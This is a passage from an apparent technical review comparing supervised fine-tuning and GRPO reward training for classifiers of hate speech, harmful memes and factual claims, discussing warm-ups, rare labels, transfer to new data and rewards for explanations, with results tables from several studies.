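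The checklist's biggest win should also be given less weight, because the training run for the label-only SFT model it beat looks like it failed. With Mistral-24B trained on HateXplain, the checklist scored 0.90 on unfamiliar data and label-only SFT scored 0.66. That SFT model scored 0.52 on one test where every other SFT model with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 0.9.

Girón and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the AUC on unfamiliar data as a percentage of the AUC on familiar data. The checklist usually scores higher on this measure, but a classifier can score well because its AUC on familiar data is low. The smallest model's checklist, trained on Measuring Hate Speech, averaged 108 per cent with an AUC of 0.68 on unfamiliar data, while its SFT version averaged 99 per cent with an AUC of 0.85. The SFT version is therefore the better choice for new data.

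In 37 of 40 comparisons, the checklist did better than simply asking a model whether a post is hateful, even though its decision tree had not been trained on the dataset used in the test.

### Fact-checking: learning to search as well as to judge

A fact-checker decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Its rationale should identify the evidence and explain how it bears on the claim. In recent systems, the model also has to search for the evidence, so a wrong verdict can come from a bad search as well as bad reasoning.

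*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with two kinds of reward training on 3-billion-parameter models. The SFT models copied reasoning written by GPT-4o. In "offline" reward training, the model received the evidence and only had to judge the claim. In "online" reward training, it had to search for the evidence first, as it would in the test. Both kinds of reward training used GRPO, with rewards for the verdict, the evidence cited and the format.

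The models trained on claims from the FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER datasets. He and colleagues tested them on those two and on three others, FEVER, SciFact and HOVER. The table shows the average percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | Training | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 46.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SFT | 45.1 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Offline rewards | 51.8 | 64.6 |
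| Qwen2.5-3B | Online rewards | 61.2 | 65.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 39.3 | 52.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SFT | 40.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Offline rewards | 43.0 | 55.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Online rewards | 56.2 | 66.8 |

Training on rewards did better than SFT on new data with both models. Online training let the model practise the searches it would need in the test, so offline training is the fairer comparison with SFT. With offline training, the lead on new data was 5.1 points for Qwen but only 0.9 for Llama. Most of Llama's improvement came from practising with the search tool.

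SFT was also a weak baseline. Even on the datasets it had trained on, it changed accuracy by barely a point, and it lowered accuracy for one of the two models. He and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of GPT-4o's reasoning without learning to verify claims. The training may also have been too light, because it used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters.

The improvement was larger when He and colleagues also required the model to cite exactly the right evidence. On the three new datasets, Qwen got both the verdict and the evidence right for 29 per cent of claims after SFT and 47 per cent after online reward training. Getting both right is a better sign of sound reasoning than a correct verdict alone. Four of the five datasets draw on Wikipedia, so the hardest test of transfer is SciFact, which uses scientific papers. On SciFact, online reward training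 beat SFT by 7.9 points with Qwen and 16.0 with Llama.

### When rewards made a fact-checker worse on new claims

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to check claims by searching the open web, starting with supervised fine-tuning on 4,361 worked examples. To produce each example, one model checked a claim while GPT-5.1 corrected its steps without access to the right verdict, so the corrections did not rely on hindsight. They kept only the checks that ended in the right verdict. Because the searches were real, the examples included the kind of messy results Qwen3-8B would get in use.

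SFT raised the average macro-F1 from 51.0 to 56.7 on three familiar datasets and from 39.4 to 44.0 on three new ones. Reward training then raised these scores to 74.0 and 52.6. Both stages helped on new data, but reward training helped about twice as much on the familiar datasets as on the new ones. The reward stage used 7,483 training claims, many not in the SFT set, so the two stages differ in data as well as method.

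The final system used a modified version of GRPO. Wang, Qiu and colleagues also tried the ordinary version, and tested it on one of the new datasets, ClaimPlus:

| Training | ClaimPlus accuracy | ClaimPlus macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| SFT, then ordinary GRPO | 52.5 | 35.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO with extra weight on rare verdicts | 58.8 | 40.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO with a bonus for efficient searching | 60.0 | 45.1 |
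| SFT, then GRPO with both changes | 65.6 | 62.2 |

Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on all three familiar datasets, by 8.9 points on average, and lowered it by 10 points on ClaimPlus. Reward training on Hateful Memes had the same effect.

The likely cause is that the model learned a shortcut, favouring common verdicts over rare ones. Only 7 per cent of the claims in the reward stage had the verdict "not enough information", and without extra weight the training signal for these claims shrank almost to nothing. On AVeriTeC, a familiar dataset that includes this verdict, ordinary GRPO raised accuracy by 5.4 points but lowered macro-F1 by 8.7, which is what happens when a model gets better at common verdicts and worse at rare ones.

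Neither change alone beat SFT on ClaimPlus, but the two together did. These are single runs, and the scores imply that ClaimPlus has only 160 test claims, so the order of the middle rows could easily change. The 18-point fall in macro-F1 is harder to attribute to chance. Ordinary GRPO would have looked like a clear success if judged only by accuracy on familiar claims.

### Automated judges

An automated judge reads two answers to the same question and decides which is better. Its rationale is a critique of both answers. Developers use judges to compare models and to provide rewards for training. A judge has only two possible verdicts, so lucky guesses are as much of a risk as they are with memes.

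*JudgeLRM* (2025) reports that reward-trained judges beat SFT-trained ones, and that SFT helps least on the kinds of judging where the largest share of examples need reasoning. This fits the idea that copying is a bigger disadvantage when the verdict depends on a difficult inference. But it is only a correlation across kinds of task, which differ in more than how much reasoning they need. *RM-R1* (2025) trains judges first on reasoning copied from stronger models and then with rewards, so we can't tell from the final scores alone which stage produced the gains.

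### The comparisons side by side

The table shows how the first method in each row did relative to the second. Figures are in points of the measure named.

| Task and study | Comparison | Familiar data | New data | Were the data matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Lin and colleagues | SFT + GRPO against SFT, reasoning first | +2.2 F1 on mixed benchmarks | Not separated | Same examples, more training |
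| Safety, Sreedhar and colleagues | Rationale SFT against label-only SFT (Llama) | About +0.5 F1 | +1.0 F1 on other datasets, +6.4 on CoSA | Yes |
| Safety, Sreedhar and colleagues | Rationale SFT + GRPO against rationale SFT | −1.1 F1 over all tests | Not separated | No, extra training on difficult examples |
| Hate speech, Girón and colleagues | Checklist against label-only SFT | −10 AUC | −2 AUC | Yes |
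| Fact-checking, He and colleagues | Offline rewards against SFT | +2 to +7 accuracy | +1 to +5 accuracy | Same source datasets, different training set-up |
| Fact-checking, He and colleagues | Online rewards against SFT | +16 accuracy | +6 to +12 accuracy | No, only rewards included search practice |
| Fact-checking, Wang, Qiu and colleagues | SFT + ordinary GRPO against SFT | +8.9 accuracy | −10.0 accuracy on one dataset | No, extra claims |
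| Fact-checking, Wang, Qiu and colleagues | SFT + modified GRPO against SFT | +17.3 macro-F1 | +8.6 macro-F1 | No, extra claims |

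## What does a supervised first stage contribute?

Reward training with GRPO improved a safety filter that had not been trained to reason before giving a verdict, but slightly hurt one that had already learned this from a stronger model. The effect of rewards seems to depend on what the model learned beforehand. Most developers begin with a supervised stage, or warm-up. The alternative is a cold start, where reward training starts from a general model that hasn't been trained on the task.

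A warm-up could help by teaching the output format. The scoring program has to find the verdict in each rollout, and if the model leaves out the required tags, a correct verdict may receive no reward. A warm-up could also teach the concepts behind the labels. A model given only the label "hateful" isn't told that comparing a religious group to animals breaks the rules while mocking a celebrity's singing may not.

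A warm-up could also make the model produce enough right answers for rewards to reinforce. This matters little with two labels, where guessing already produces many right answers and the danger is rewarding lucky guesses. With many labels, the model may hardly ever propose a rare one. If a warm-up makes the model propose it once in ten attempts instead of once in a thousand, the share of groups of sixteen attempts that contain it rises from 1.6 to 81 per cent.

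### A few examples can teach the format

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested how little a warm-up can contain. They trained OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some warm-ups used only trivial additions, each with a question, a line of reasoning between tags and an answer. In one version the sums were wrong, as in 655 + 115 = 26. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved in at least one of two attempts.

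| Warm-up | Score after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0 |
| Full worked solutions | 60.7 |
| Eight additions, correct | 60.9 |
| Eight additions, wrong | 69.3 |

The 8.4-point difference between the last two rows probably reflects variation between training runs, since wrong sums shouldn't teach more than correct ones. But nearly all the other sets of additions, with up to 256 examples, also led to better results than the worked solutions. The large gain over the cold start is therefore hard to explain by anything except the format.

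Misra and colleagues also planted mistakes in the worked solutions, using 360 combinations of error type, position and frequency. Before GRPO, the average score fell from 43.6 per cent with clean solutions to 13.8 per cent when every solution contained an error. After GRPO, the average at every error rate was within half a point of the result for clean solutions, and the worst single combination was 1.8 points below it.

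This doesn't justify training a meme classifier on nonsensical explanations in the supervised first stage. With only two labels, the classifier would often guess correctly and be rewarded despite a bad argument, so rewards would correct its reasoning much more slowly.

### Flawed rationales in a yes-or-no task

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, tried something similar on a task with two labels. The model reads two passages from a company's filings and decides whether a number in one refers to the same fact as a number in the other. For example, a table in the mining company BHP's annual report gives 1,257,674 treasury shares for 2024, and a paragraph elsewhere repeats the figure. To decide, the model has to find each number, work out what it measures, and check that the company and date are the same.

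Eight annotators wrote rationales for 10,000 pairs of numbers, and two financial experts checked them. Another 100,000 pairs had only labels. Pang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and measured F1 for the "same fact" label on annual reports:

| Warm-up | After warm-up | After rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.1 |
| 10,000 human rationales | 59.4 | 83.2 |
| 1,000 human rationales | 49.1 | 82.3 |
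| 1,000 rationales, a quarter of them wrong | about 47 | 82.6 |

The number of rationales mattered a lot before reward training but hardly at all afterwards. When GPT-4.1 rewrote a quarter of the 1,000 human rationales to contain mistakes while following the same steps, the result barely changed. This is a milder test than the one on GSM8K, because 750 of the rationales were still correct.

(The 6.1-point lead over the cold start is less certain. The paper's results table lists 100,000 pairs for the cold-start model, but its text mentions only 10,000. If the text is right, some of the lead could come from more data.)

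Pang and colleagues conclude that the warm-up teaches a procedure. Their evidence comes from the words at which a model's answer could go either way. After a warm-up, these were often words about the task, such as "different" and "annual". In the cold-start model, they were more often general connectives such as "but" and "because".

If the procedure is what matters, a model could write the rationales. Pang and colleagues gave a large Qwen model the four steps and two examples, but withheld the correct answer so that it couldn't use it as a shortcut. A warm-up on 1,000 of its rationales led to a final F1 of 83.6, slightly better than a warm-up on 10,000 human ones. A warm-up on a large model's unguided reasoning led to only 79.4. The ranking was the same for classifying bank transactions into 62 purposes, with 87.9 for guided rationales, 87.2 for human ones and 85.6 for unguided reasoning.

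They call problems of this sort "patterned" and include fact-checking and most classification among them. Memes fit this description only partly. The steps are always much the same (describe the picture, read the caption, combine them, apply the policy), but different memes require different knowledge, which the steps don't supply. Classifying the printer meme depends on noticing that printing banknotes is a crime. The rationale-SFT model followed every step and still read the meme as "financial empowerment."

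### Five warm-ups for a meme classifier

Mei and colleagues provide the best comparison of warm-ups on memes. They prepared Qwen2.5-VL-7B for Hateful Memes in five ways, then gave every version the same reward training. One version had no warm-up, one learned the labels "hateful" and "benign", and one learned to copy human rationales. The other two learned more detailed labels, which name the type of attack and the group attacked. For one of these, the prompt also included a policy manual that defined each category, such as dehumanising, which it defined as presenting a group as subhuman.

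The model wrote an explanation before its verdict in all the tests below. The last column shows how closely GPT-4o mini rated the final explanations as matching human ones, out of 10.

| Warm-up | Macro-F1 before rewards | Macro-F1 after rewards | Change | Final explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 73.3 | +7.4 | 5.2 |
| Hateful or benign labels | 74.1 | 73.5 | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| Human rationales | 72.2 | 79.2 | +7.0 | 5.7 |
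| Detailed labels | 72.5 | 78.9 | +6.4 | 5.6 |
| Detailed labels with policy manual | 74.3 | 81.1 | +6.8 | 6.2 |

The score after SFT predicted the final score poorly. Simple labels and the policy manual were 0.2 points apart before reward training and 7.6 points apart after it. Simple labels scored higher than human rationales after SFT, but 5.7 points lower after reward training.

Mei and colleagues write that the simple-label model ended up below the one with no warm-up. Its explanations were worse, and so was its ability to name the attack and the target, but it finished 0.2 points ahead at classifying memes as hateful or benign, a difference of about two of the 1,000 test memes.

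The most successful warm-up trained the model to output only category names, without explanations, and put the definitions in the prompt. This suggests that the model could already write an argument but didn't know what counted as an attack under the policy. But human rationales did almost as well, even though they exist only for hateful memes (2,982 of them in the training set), so the model never saw a person explain why a meme was harmless.

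Models trained first on detailed labels also had an advantage, because they had already practised identifying attack types and targets, which the first half of the reward training required. But that can't explain why simple labels did so badly, since the model with no warm-up hadn't practised this either and still gained 7.4 points.

The manual's benefit also depends partly on the rest of the training recipe. With ordinary GRPO, adding the manual to detailed labels raised the final macro-F1 by only 1.3 points, from 74.5 to 75.8. The rest of the rise to 81.1 came from starting with the detailed categories and from an extra reward for confident, correct verdicts. The manual helped much more with identifying the type of attack, raising F1 from 61.2 to 70.8 even with ordinary GRPO.

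### Did rewards beat labels or copied explanations?

Without those additions, reward training did not beat label-only SFT in this study. The label-only model answered immediately, while the GRPO model had a warm-up on detailed labels and explained itself first. These are the macro-F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, answering immediately | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
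| Labels, explaining first | 74.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| Ordinary GRPO, explaining first | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| Full ExPO-HM recipe, explaining first | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO also lost to immediate answers on all three datasets, by 8.5 points on Hateful Memes.

Mei and colleagues trained the "SFT" model in the second row on labels and only prompted it to explain. They list it among the systems that explain before they decide, so it is easy to mistake for a model trained on explanations. They also tried SFT on the model's own correct attempts, but left it out of the main comparison because label training consistently did better. GRPO's lead on MAMI and PrideMM is therefore over a model that had no training in writing explanations.

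The warm-up results allow a fairer comparison. The model had a macro-F1 of 72.2 after the warm-up alone, in which it learned to copy human rationales, and 73.3 after training with rewards alone. On familiar memes, the two methods were almost equal when used separately, and combining them gave a score about six points higher than either.

### Why a good SFT score can mislead

In mathematics, too, a higher score after SFT does not reliably lead to a higher score after training on rewards. In a much larger study, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set-up, the score after SFT explained only 43 per cent of the variation in the score after GRPO. Training on the same examples for eight epochs instead of two raised the SFT score but lowered the final score. Training on the shortest examples also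 raised the SFT score quickly but left less to gain from rewards. Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between the SFT score and the final score.

A likely reason is that long SFT makes a model's answers too similar, which leaves GRPO with more silent groups.

That might have happened to the simple-label model on Hateful Memes. It had already trained on the same memes for up to three epochs, and Mei and colleagues kept the version with the best validation score. If it had memorised the labels, most of its groups would have been silent. But a model can memorise detailed labels too, and training on those did no harm, so memorisation is at best part of the explanation. The starting score may also matter. Saha and colleagues also warmed up their CHIL models with simple labels, and one that started from 60.4 on Hateful Memes then gained 18 points.

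Kang and colleagues found two better predictors of the final score. One is the loss on reasoning examples that the model hasn't trained on, which rises when SFT has gone on too long. The other is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts. The second measure is useless for a yes-or-no classifier, because random guessing would be right at least once in 16 attempts on nearly every input. Sampling a group of answers for each training meme and counting the groups whose answers disagree would be more informative.

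### Labels that a model never tries

The choice of warm-up changed the Hateful Memes results by a few points. On a task with rare labels, skipping the warm-up can lower scores much more. Kmainasi and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on Hateful Memes and on ArMeme, which has four classes. Two of them, "not a meme" and "other", each make up about 5 per cent of the data. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

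| Warm-up | Hateful Memes, before → after GRPO | ArMeme, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.28 → 0.33 |
| Labels and explanations | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| The same with detailed labels | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.51 → 0.56 |
| The same with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4.1 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.54 → 0.58 |

On Hateful Memes, the cold start scored about three points lower than the simplest warm-up and did as well as training to copy labels and explanations without rewards. On ArMeme, it scored 25 points lower than the simplest warm-up.

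However, the cold-start model classified about 70.9 per cent of the ArMeme memes correctly, compared with 64.2 per cent for the model trained only to copy labels and explanations. Its F1 scores were probably close to 0.82 on the largest class, 0.51 on propaganda and zero on the two rare classes, which would give a macro-F1 of 0.33. If so, it failed in the same way as the reward-trained model of prosecutors' decisions, which almost never predicted the rare verdicts. SFT avoids this because it can teach the model a label that the model never predicts on its own.

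The other contents of the warm-up made little difference to the ArMeme result. Adding detailed labels raised the score before reward training by eight points, but the final score was two points lower than with only simple labels and explanations. (The paper's text attributes the higher of these two final scores to detailed labels, but its table shows the reverse.) All the figures come from one random seed, and Kmainasi and colleagues did not include the cold start in their significance tests. The two-point gap could easily be due to noise, though it would take a lot of noise to produce a gap of 25 points.

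This comparison has no warm-up on labels alone, so it can't show whether the explanations helped. The labels by themselves may have been enough for the rare classes. The models with a warm-up also trained for five more epochs than the cold-start model.

The paper's "Cross-Dataset Analysis" is not a test of transfer, because it only puts the results of separately trained models side by side.

### Explanations first, labels second

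In the studies discussed so far, rewards followed the supervised stage. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used explanations as a warm-up for training on labels, without rewards.

They first asked GPT-4o to suggest Wikipedia searches for each training meme. They then asked it to explain the text, the picture and the two together, using the search results. For a meme that mentions the Holocaust, the explanation could therefore include the historical facts that a viewer needs. Both prompts included the correct label and the group under attack.

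Training on written explanations usually means putting the explanation and the label in one target, so that the model explains before it decides. This did worse than training on labels alone on all three meme datasets and with both model sizes. On Hateful Memes, the 7-billion-parameter model had a macro-F1 of 70.9 with the combined target and 75.2 with labels only.

Xu and colleagues then separated the two in ProKDA, which trains the model on the explanations in stage 1 and on the bare labels in stage 2. Stage 3 uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the right label to the wrong one on memes where it is still unsure. DPO raises the probability of one given answer relative to another, so the model doesn't write its own answers as it would in GRPO.

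| Stages | Macro-F1, 3 billion parameters | Macro-F1, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| Explanations | 68.4 | 74.6 |
| Labels | 71.1 | 75.2 |
| Explanations, then labels | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| Labels, then DPO | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| All three | 80.2 | 83.4 |

Training the models on explanations first added 6.6 points to the larger model's score and 4.9 to the smaller one's. Imitating explanations clearly improved these meme classifiers, even though whoever wrote them already knew the answers.

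Some of the gain may come from extra training. Training on labels and then with DPO did nearly as well without any explanations, and a model that learns explanations and then labels trains for twice as many epochs as one that learns only labels. A control trained on labels for the same total number of epochs would help separate the effect of the explanations from that of the extra training. With DPO in both cases, the explanation stage added 3.1 points for the larger model.

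Interference between explaining and classifying, which Xu and colleagues blame for the combined target's poor result, doesn't seem to be the whole cause. The stage 1 targets also contain both an explanation and the label, yet after stage 1 alone the larger model scored 74.6, nearly four points more than with the combined target. One difference is that the stage 1 model answered yes or no immediately in the test, while the model trained on the combined target had to write an explanation first. Shi and colleagues also found that models trained on explanations often did better when they didn't write one before the verdict.

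For the same reason, ProKDA's verdicts don't depend on any written reasoning, though it can explain a meme on request. Three students with experience annotating hateful memes rated the soundness of its explanations at 3.67 out of 5, up from 2.14 before training.

Comparing scores between meme studies is usually unsafe, but it's more reasonable here because Xu and colleagues copied the training settings of Mei and colleagues, and the two teams' label-only models scored 75.2 and 75.0 on Hateful Memes. Training on explanations and then labels raised the score to 81.8 without rewards, while the full ExPO-HM recipe, which uses rewards, reached 81.1. On familiar memes, a good supervised curriculum was about as effective as a good warm-up followed by rewards.

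### Stronger models gain less

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied how the value of a warm-up changes with the starting model. They trained four vision-language models on problems with diagrams and charts, using worked solutions from larger models of the same family. These are average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | No training | GRPO, cold start | SFT, then GRPO | Gain from warm-up |
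|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 1.0 |

The strongest model gained least from the warm-up. With DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards groups of rollouts that all earn the same reward, the gain fell steadily from 7.0 points for the weakest model to −0.1 for the strongest. Yu and colleagues attribute this to weak models getting most problems wrong in every rollout, so the warm-up gives them some right answers to learn from. That explanation fits ArMeme's rare labels, but not a choice between "hateful" and "benign".

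Their other finding could matter more for classifiers. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO without a warm-up, its reward on the training problems kept rising, but after a while its accuracy on the test benchmarks began to fall. With a warm-up, it earned lower rewards in training but did better on the benchmarks. The warm-up reduced this overfitting but didn't remove it.

Classification gives a model more opportunities to be right for a bad reason. Kmainasi and colleagues saw a version of this on ArMeme, where the model's reasoning got shorter while its rewards rose. A supervised warm-up on GPT-4.1's reasoning partly prevented the shortening, and they added a reward for length to address the rest.

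### Choosing a warm-up

For a task with rare labels, the warm-up needs to include those labels, and the ArMeme result suggests skipping the warm-up is a serious mistake. If the verdict depends on a written policy, the Hateful Memes comparison favours teaching the policy's categories and definitions, which is also cheaper than collecting human rationales. A task with a fixed procedure seems to need about a thousand rationales that follow it, and a few errors in them do little harm.

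Rationales help more when a model lacks facts. ProKDA's explanations can clarify an old television reference or a historical allusion, which a list of attack types can't do. A model that already knows the facts and the policy may need only enough examples to learn the format. This is probably the most common case for developers who can afford to train one of today's strongest models, because those models are far more capable than any in these studies.

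Simple labels are the riskiest choice for a yes-or-no task when SFT on them already scores well. CHIL's results show that they can work, but a developer should check that the model's answers still vary before spending money on reward training.

### Does the benefit reach new data?

Nearly all of this evidence is in-domain, including all the results on memes. A policy manual for Hateful Memes might even make transfer to Harm-P worse, because it would teach the narrow definition of hate more thoroughly.

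Yu and colleagues tested their models on other kinds of task. On general questions about images, SFT and reward training mostly scored within two points of each other. On text-only benchmarks, cold-start GRPO did slightly worse than SFT, and GRPO with a warm-up did at least as well as SFT. The source of the copied solutions mattered more. Solutions from a mixture of sources damaged other skills more than solutions from the same family of models, which did little damage, as the theory about another writer's words would predict.

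Pang and colleagues have the most relevant results. They trained only on annual reports but also tested on share prospectuses, which have different contents and layouts. The definition of a match is the same for both, so a lower score on prospectuses can't come from a change in what the labels mean.

| Training | F1, annual reports | F1, prospectuses | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.6 | 40.8 | 22.8 |
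| Rationales | 59.4 | 55.7 | 3.7 |
| Rewards, cold start | 77.1 | 71.5 | 5.6 |
| Rationales, then rewards | 83.2 | 73.6 | 9.6 |

The model trained on rationales used a tenth as many training examples as the label-only model. It did worse on familiar documents but 14.9 points better on unfamiliar ones, mostly because of higher recall. On prospectuses, the label-only model found 34 per cent of the matching pairs and the model trained on rationales found 58 per cent, though their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 76.8 and 78.0 per cent.

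Training with rewards from a cold start did far better than training on rationales for both kinds of document. If the cold-start model trained on the same 10,000 pairs, as in the paper's text, this is direct evidence that rewards work better on new data. If it trained on 100,000, as in the table, the extra examples could account for some of the 15.8-point lead on prospectuses.

Adding a supervised warm-up before reward training improved results by 6.1 points on annual reports but only 2.1 on prospectuses. With 1,000 rationales instead of 10,000, the gain from the warm-up fell from 5.2 points to 0.6.

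## Does rewarding the explanation improve the reasoning?

An outcome reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a sound argument, so several teams have added a second reward that depends on the explanation. Graders usually rate the resulting explanations higher, but the evidence that the second reward helps on new data is much weaker. In the harmful-meme study that tested this, it had no measurable effect on transfer. A fact-checking experiment found a large benefit, but its results came from single training runs.

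### Matching a reference explanation

One way to score an explanation is to compare it with one that people already consider good. Kmainasi and colleagues do this with METEOR, a measure from machine translation that counts matching words, including synonyms and different forms of the same word. Their model writes private reasoning, then a label, then an explanation for the reader. The reward adds five scores, each between 0 and 1:

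R = 0.35 · format + 0.35 · label + 0.12 · METEOR + 0.10 · reasoning length + 0.08 · explanation length

The METEOR score applies only to the explanation, which comes after the label and so can't influence it. The private reasoning could influence the label, but it is rewarded only for being long enough, so nothing in this design directly rewards good reasoning before the label.

METEOR also has little effect on the reward. Raising an explanation's METEOR score by 0.1 adds only 0.012. The explanation-length score peaks at 100 words and falls off quickly, so a 60-word explanation earns about 0.07 less reward than a 100-word one, nearly six times the effect of a 0.1 change in METEOR.

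Even so, this reward works well for training a model to write like the references. On Hateful Memes, the untrained model's explanations had a METEOR score of about 0.2. After GRPO from a cold start, the score was 0.47, close to the 0.48 of a model trained to copy the reference explanations.

An explanation can use much of the reference's wording without making the same argument. The "financial empowerment" explanation of the printer meme went wrong only in its inference, so it would still score well on word matching. Kmainasi and colleagues treat METEOR as a measure of similarity to the references, not of valid logic. Their experiments don't isolate the METEOR term, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

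### Asking a second model to check the argument

CHIL, the reward-training method that Saha and colleagues tested on memes, needs no reference explanation. A smaller language model acts as a verifier. It receives the caption, the main model's description and inference, and the verdict, but not the picture, and its prompt says not to judge whether the verdict is right. It gives a score from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

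- Does the inference connect a specific thing in the picture with specific words in the caption?
- Does each step rest on evidence that the main model has stated?
- Does the verdict follow from the inference?

Adding the three scores and dividing by 9 gives s, which lies between 0 and 1.

These questions are easier than deciding whether a meme is harmful, so Saha and colleagues think a model with 4 billion parameters can answer them. But the questions don't cover the mistake in the "financial empowerment" explanation, which can be found only by checking its verdict against the label. The explanation connects the banknotes with the caption, relies on stated evidence and reaches a verdict that follows from its inference, so it would probably score well on all three questions.

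CHIL's reward therefore combines the label with the verifier's score:

R = ±1 + 0.4 · c · s

The first term is +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The factor c is 1 for a right verdict and 0.25 for a wrong one, so a well-argued mistake earns only a little extra. Here is a group of four rollouts, two right and two wrong, with the advantages that GRPO calculates from their rewards:

| Verdict | Verifier's score (s) | Reward | Advantage |
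|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Right | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.91 | −0.97 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | −0.97 | −1.03 |

With the outcome reward alone, the advantages would be 1, 1, −1 and −1. Adding the verifier changes each by at most 0.07, so when a group contains both right and wrong verdicts, the advantages still depend mostly on whether the verdict is right.

When all the verdicts agree, only the verifier's scores make the rewards differ. Suppose all four verdicts are right and the verifier's scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The rewards are 1.36, 1.32, 1.24 and 1.20, and the advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training penalizes the last rollout more than either of the wrong ones in the mixed group, even though its verdict was right.

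The weight of 0.4 makes no difference here, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. A weight of 0.04 would give the same four advantages. A small weight limits the verifier's influence only in mixed groups, which become rarer as the model improves. If a model is right on 97 per cent of its attempts at a meme, 78 per cent of its groups of eight will be unanimous. Most of the signal late in training can therefore come from the verifier, including any errors it makes.

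The same cancellation happens when every verdict is wrong. If all the rollouts called the printer meme benign, the best-argued one would get a positive advantage. Saha and colleagues award this partial credit so that the model can still learn to argue well about memes it gets wrong. But GRPO applies the advantage to the whole rollout, so it also makes the wrong verdict at the end more likely.

### Rewarding explanations that settle the question

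Mei and colleagues use neither a reference nor a verifier. Their idea is that good reasoning should leave the model sure of the right answer. After the model has written an explanation e of a meme x, they look at the probability π that it gives to each possible verdict d, and calculate the conditional decision entropy (CDE):

H(d | e, x) = − Σ π(d | e, x) log π(d | e, x)

The sum runs over the possible verdicts. CDE is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it gives two verdicts equal probability.

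In their ExPO-HM recipe, a well-formed answer earns 1 point and a right verdict earns another. CDE then adds or subtracts a little, depending on whether the verdict was right. With two labels, it works out like this:

| Probability of the chosen verdict | CDE | Extra reward if right | Extra reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.06 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| 90% | 0.33 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0 | +0.20 |

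A hesitant wrong answer gets a bonus, but it still earns much less than a right one. As with CHIL, the extra reward matters most when the whole group agrees on the verdict.

CDE depends on the meme as well as the explanation, so if the model is already confident in its verdict from the meme alone, CDE will be low whatever explanation it writes. A low value is evidence that the explanation led to the verdict only if the model was less certain before writing it.

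### Better explanations, but no better transfer

To measure what CHIL's verifier contributes, Saha and colleagues compared CHIL with outcome-only GRPO on models trained on MuPHI. GPT-5.4-mini, which was not used in training, graded explanations of the 96 test memes against the gold rationales. Each grade is the average of four scores out of 3 and one out of 1, so the maximum is 2.6. The last two columns show the verifier's effect on macro-F1, in points.

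| Model | Quality, label-only SFT | Quality, outcome reward | Quality, with verifier | In-domain change | Change on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.263 | 2.250 | 2.327 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.233 | 2.254 | 2.321 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2.260 | 2.271 | 2.301 | +5.3 | −1.5 |

Accuracy and explanation quality changed almost independently. Outcome rewards raised the two Qwen models' in-domain macro-F1 by seven or eight points over label-only SFT but hardly changed the quality of their explanations. Adding the verifier improved all three models' explanations but had no detectable effect on transfer. The three changes on new datasets were all smaller than 2.3 points, the standard deviation between runs with different random seeds.

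The improvements in quality are also small. The paper describes the gain for Qwen3-VL as 7.7 points, but it is 0.077 out of 3, or about 3 per cent of the scale. The largest gain on any one question was 0.187 out of 3, for identifying why a meme is harmful or benign. Over 96 memes, that equals raising 18 explanations by one grade each.

The clearest evidence that the explanations themselves improved comes from Qwen3-VL, because its macro-F1 stayed the same. InternVL3 classified about five more memes correctly with the verifier than without it. An explanation that argues for the right verdict is naturally closer to the gold rationale, so those extra correct verdicts alone could explain InternVL3's small gain in explanation quality.

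In this same comparison, InternVL3 transferred worse after CHIL than after label-only SFT, contrary to the study's main results. Outcome-only GRPO produced 2.2 points of the 3.7-point fall, so the verifier isn't responsible for most of it. Averaged over the three models, CHIL beat label-only SFT by 0.8 points here and by 2.7 in the main results.

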